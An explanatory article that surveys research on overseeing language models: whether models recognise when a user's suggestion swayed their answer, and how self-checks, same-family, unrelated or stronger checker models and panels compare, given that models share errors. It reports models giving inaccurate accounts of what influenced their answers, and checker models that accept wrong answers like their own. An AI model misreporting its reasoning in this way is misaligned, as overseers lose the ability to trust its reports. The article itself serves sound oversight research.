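To judge its own confidence, a model may need to know where an answer came from. If a user suggests 1869 and the model then says 1869, the agreement supports the date only if the model would have given it anyway. Observers in Koehler and Beauregard's study mistakenly treated a guess that another person had influenced as independent confirmation.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a user's suggestion has influenced their answer. Each model answered a question that came with a suggested answer, then named any information it had relied on. It also answered the question four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but at most once in the four attempts without it. It counted as not influential if the model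 rejected it or gave the same answer in at least three of those four attempts. The researchers excluded the cases in between.

Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions it credits and the share of other suggestions it correctly leaves out. A model would score 0.50 by guessing, by always crediting the suggestion, or by never crediting it. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

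The researchers trained four open models on their own responses, rewriting only the final statement so that it was correct about whether the suggestion had mattered. Balanced accuracy rose from a range of 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on the same statements in shuffled order left one model at 0.50, so the improvement did not come from learning the format.

Those scores somewhat overstate what the trained models learned. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89 without using any information about the model, because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. The harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where this rule is no better than chance. Three of the trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on that test, compared with 0.49 to 0.68 before training, so they had learned something that a user couldn't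 find out by comparing the answer with the suggestion.

One model trained to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning scored 0.74 for acknowledgements there but 0.50 for those in the final answer, which is the part a user reads. Training on user suggestions alone made a model worse at recognising the influence of other sources, such as the output of a software tool. Training on four kinds of source helped with some new kinds but hardly with notes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts.

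Zhou, Sang and colleagues do not claim that the trained models introspect, since a model might predict its dependence on a suggestion from the question and the suggestion alone. The models' statements also concern their answers rather than their confidence, so a suggestion that raised a model's confidence from 60% to 95% without changing its answer would count as having no influence. Comparing the model's stated confidence with and without the suggestion would reveal that effect, but it requires asking the question again.

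## Who should check a model's stated uncertainty, the model itself or another one?

When a model answers a question and says it is 90% sure, an overseer can ask the same model or a different one to check the response. An unrelated or stronger model usually catches more wrong answers than the model itself does. But a second checker helps less than its overall record suggests, because models share many of their mistakes. In nearly all the published comparisons, the checker judges whether an answer is right, not whether the stated confidence is too high. These comparisons are still relevant to stated confidence, because a checker that identifies wrong answers also shows where high confidence was misplaced.

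| Checker | What it can know | Main source of bias | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | What the model knows, plus any private information | Ownership bias and repeated mistakes | A short follow-up question |
| Same model, new conversation | Much the same | Repeated mistakes | Reading the question and answer again |
| Model from the same family | Similar facts, or more if it is larger | Accepting reasoning like its own | Running a second model |
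| Unrelated model | Partly different facts | Mistakes that most models make | Running a second model, often another company's |
| Stronger model | Facts and methods that the first model lacks | Mistakes that strong models share | A higher price per answer |
| Correctness model | How often similar answers were right | A record that no longer fits | Hundreds or thousands of graded answers, then little per check |

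### Asking the same model again

Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is the easiest way to check a model's answer, but the reply can be less informative than the confidence the model has already stated. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked three models in a separate turn whether their answers about tables were correct. These follow-up judgments had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61, close to chance. Gemini's original stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.507 for its follow-up judgments. Ownership bias may have contributed, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

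Starting a new conversation removes the ownership bias but not the model's mistaken beliefs. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each in a second prompt whether its choice was correct. The baseline was the probability the model had given its chosen option, adjusted for the option's length. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.555 with the baseline and 0.886 with the second prompt.

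The results were much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Qwen's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so TinyLlama was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that answers with a myth will probably make the same mistake when it checks the answer, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Phalod also found that the option's probability without the length adjustment was often as good a signal as the second prompt, and it takes no extra computation.

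Stronger models may gain less from a second call to check their answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered about 100 trivia questions. The confidence they stated with their answers already had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek. When a second call asked for the probability that the answer was true, AUROC rose to 0.959 for Sonnet and fell to 0.920 for DeepSeek. These differences could easily be chance, because each model made fewer than ten errors.

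### Repeated samples can agree on the same mistake

A model can also check itself by answering the same question several times, and the overseer can treat agreement among the answers as confidence. In the trivia study, the models answered each question three more times. All three new answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. As a measure of confidence, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below the AUROC of the models' stated confidence.

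On harder questions, agreement among a model's samples can be almost worthless as a sign that its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. In those cases, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all cases, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so an overseer would have learned very little from high agreement.

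Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. An overseer who samples multiple-choice answers repeatedly should therefore shuffle the options between samples.

Larger models do not seem to make fewer consistent mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent errors, meaning those a model repeated in each of 15 further samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many consistent ones, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

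Self-checking is weakest on errors that the model makes consistently. Measuring how much the samples varied gave an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, partly because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. But asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on them, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors.

### Does it matter whether the checker is related?

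Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, made the broadest comparison, with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Each checker read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about them and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers then calculated how much more often accepted solutions were right than the solver's solutions in general:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

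If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain in accuracy is 15 percentage points, and an accepted answer deserves 75% confidence.

The gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked those of other models in their family, and largest when they checked those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. Models also accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

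Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already done so while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

These comparisons differ in more than model family. A strong model's own errors are mostly on problems it finds hard, and its high accuracy leaves little room for improvement. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker and make mistakes it can easily spot. Lu and colleagues also count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company makes both, so some "cross-family" pairs are fairly closely related.

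Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on different models' internal states to detect Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions. They compared models related to Qwen2.5-7B with unrelated models of similar size. A classifier that used Qwen2.5-7B's own states had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Checker | Relation to Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC alone | AUROC combined with Qwen2.5-7B's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
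| Qwen2.5-3B | Smaller relative | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Smaller, unrelated | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Larger relative | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Larger, unrelated | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Here the checker's size mattered much more than its family. Replacing a small checker with a large one raised AUROC by about 0.06, while replacing one from the target's own family with an unrelated model raised it by 0.005 at most. Unrelated models had a slightly larger advantage when the researchers combined two models' states, where different knowledge should help most. All these figures come from one target model and one set of questions.

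A later study, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), found even less benefit from mixing families. It used classifiers trained on the internal states of 15 open models to judge whether fixed statements were true. Errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

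The studies may disagree because they gave the checkers different things to read. Lu and colleagues' checkers read solutions that another model had written, and a checker may be persuaded by reasoning that is familiar to it. Gorbett and colleagues' models read short statements that none of them had written, and the researchers point out that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. Checking answers that a model wrote is closer to Lu and colleagues' setup, so an unrelated checker is a sensible default unless it is much less accurate than an available related model.

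### When a stronger checker helps

Whether a checker needs to be stronger than the model it checks depends on the task. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model check another's answer and measured the probability the checker assigned to the answer's words. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, checkers only slightly more accurate than the answering model did as well as far more accurate ones. On TriviaQA, where a checker must know the right fact to recognise a wrong one, much more accurate checkers had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for slightly more accurate ones.

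Solutions to mathematical and logical problems are often easier to check than to produce. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on school mathematics, competition mathematics and Sudoku than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A filled-in Sudoku grid takes moments to check, but checking who won a 1923 boxing match requires knowing or looking up the winner.

If there is enough compute to check every answer with a stronger model, that model could usually answer the questions itself. The stronger model makes more sense as a second stage. In Gorbett and Jana's method, the checker reads the answer once and writes nothing, which takes little compute for short answers, and the system has the stronger model answer only when the checker seems to disagree with the first answer. All the models they tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and every checker was at least as accurate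 as the model it checked.

A correctness model gets its advantage from graded answers, which can matter more than its size or family. Moran and Whiting trained a very simple one, a classifier that uses surface features of a model's reasoning about its own confidence, such as length and the number of words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of six benchmarks, the classifier matched or beat the model's own confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. It takes almost no compute to run, but it needs a record of graded answers and access to the model's written reasoning.

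### How often do different models make the same mistake?

An overseer who uses a second model to check a first needs the second to give low confidence to the answers the first got wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Errors may therefore overlap more as models improve.

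The overlap can be even larger in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which one.

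Tan and colleagues' result seems to contradict these. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama3.1-70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. But this percentage is based on all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. The trivia and science questions also had no listed options, so many more wrong answers were possible. Neither figure measures how often the second model would accept the first one's wrong answer when asked to check it.

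Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average across 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Adding more models helps little when their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

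$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because the correct labels were majority votes of 100 people on items that were often ambiguous, but unanimous agreement among the nine models still did not justify confidence close to 100%.

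### Two checkers and 200 wrong answers

Suppose a model has given 200 wrong answers, and one checker catches 80 of them while a second catches 100. If the second is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the first missed it, it will catch half of the 120 that the first missed, and 60 errors will pass both. But if 76 of its 100 catches are errors the first also caught, it will catch only 24 of those 120, and 96 will pass both.

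This affects how confident an overseer should be in the answers that pass. Suppose the model also gave 800 correct answers and both checkers accept all of them. An overseer who assumes the checkers miss errors independently will expect 60 undetected errors, which would make 93% of the accepted answers right. With 96 undetected errors, the actual figure is 89%, so the overseer will be overconfident by almost four points.

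Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of errors that pass both checks. If the checkers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of $r$, this share is

$$m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $m_1$ is 0.6 and $m_2$ is 0.5. The table gives the formula's results for these checkers, using the correlations Gorbett and colleagues found across and within families.

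| Correlation between misses | Errors that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 60 |
| 0.26 (average across families) | 73 |
| 0.36 (average within families) | 78 |
| 0.73 (second checker catches 24 of the first's misses) | 96 |
| Highest possible | 100 |

Replacing a typical second checker from the same family with a typical unrelated model would catch about five more errors. Keeping the same-family correlation of 0.36 but using a second checker that catches 120 errors on its own, rather than 100, would catch about twelve more, leaving 65 uncaught. This is why Gorbett and colleagues found that lower correlation between families made so little difference to the number of shared errors.

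However, averages are a poor guide to any particular pair of models. Across the pairs and datasets in the study, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer needs to know how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches, which is easy to count on a set of graded answers.

Correlations between pairs can also be misleading when there are many checkers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 frontier models and found that, on open-ended problems, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied. When every model fails, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. The models almost never all failed together on multiple-choice versions of the problems, so multiple-choice tests can make a panel of models look safer than it will be in ordinary use.

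### What the model can add to an outside check

The best argument for asking the model itself is that Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage in doing so on factual questions where two models disagreed. An overseer most needs help with these questions, because either the model or its checker may be right.

Private information is most useful as an addition to an outside check. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, combining Qwen2.5-7B's own states with those of an unrelated 3-billion-parameter model worked better than using either alone. But adding the 7B model's states to those of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B gave no improvement. A model's own signals may matter most when no stronger checker is available, which will often be the case for the strongest models.

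Both studies used internal states, but stated confidence is easier to obtain, and for Sonnet and DeepSeek it was a good guide on trivia questions. An overseer should therefore record the confidence a model states with its answer, even when another model does the checking. If the model also checks itself in a new conversation, it should still have much of its private information, because it can reread the question and reach a similar internal state. Researchers have yet to test this directly.

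### Testing a checker before relying on it

An overseer can't tell from a checker's general reputation how well it will judge a particular model. Four practices would help, though some have more direct support than others.

| Practice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Measure the checker on answers the model has just produced | Tested on models |
| Report calibration and resolution separately | Follows from the definitions, and results from models and people show that the two can diverge |
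| Have the checker answer before it sees the model's answer | Tested on people, only indirectly on models |
| Correct known bias using past answers | Tested on models |

The first practice matters most when a model checks itself, as Khullar and colleagues showed for code. When another model is the judge, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known answers. They found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as correct.

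The test should include correct answers as well as errors, since a checker that rejects everything would catch all 200 errors in the example. False alarms can be common. In the study of Sonnet and DeepSeek, Sonnet compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and found that Wikipedia did not contradict 15 of them.

A checker can improve resolution while worsening calibration, so the two need separate measures to show how it helps. When Sonnet took its second look at the trivia answers, AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.959, but ECE, which measures calibration error, also rose, from 0.048 to 0.075. The second look may therefore be better for choosing which answers to verify but worse for estimating the probability that each is correct.

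The idea of having the checker answer first comes mainly from research on people, who trust an answer more when they see it before making their own guess. In the closest test on models, Gorbett and Jana used the same checkers in two ways. They had each checker answer the question independently and compared its answer with the given one, and they also had it label the given answer as correct or incorrect.

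| AUROC | Checker answers independently | Checker is asked whether the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.756 | 0.518 |
| TriviaQA, without supporting text | 0.789 | 0.526 |
| School arithmetic problems | 0.898 | 0.603 |

Answering independently worked much better, but the order may not be the reason. A checker that answers an arithmetic problem can write out its working, whereas the yes-or-no question allowed no reasoning. To test the effect of order alone, researchers would have to let the checker solve the problem in both conditions, before seeing the model's answer in one and after seeing it in the other. Until then, having the checker answer first is a reasonable precaution, and its main drawback is having to generate a second answer.

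Correcting known bias is the best tested of the four, as the work on correctness models showed. But the overseer has to repeat the correction when the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.

All of these tests depend on accurate reference answers. In the trivia study, automatic grading put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86% and Sonnet's at 88%. After the researchers read every supposed error, corrected the grades and dropped one disputed question, the figures rose to 91% and 92%. One reference answer listed ten Grand Slam tennis titles for Jimmy Connors, so the correct answer of eight was marked wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 91% of the time would have looked five points overconfident under the original grading.

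The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so they would not have noticed wrong answers marked correct. Reading a random sample of both kinds would give a fairer estimate. It would also guard against the risk that a model used as the grader may share the mistakes of the model being checked or the checker, making both look better than they are.

When no reference answers exist, contradictions can still reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. The test misses shared errors when both models accept the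 false statement and reject the true one.
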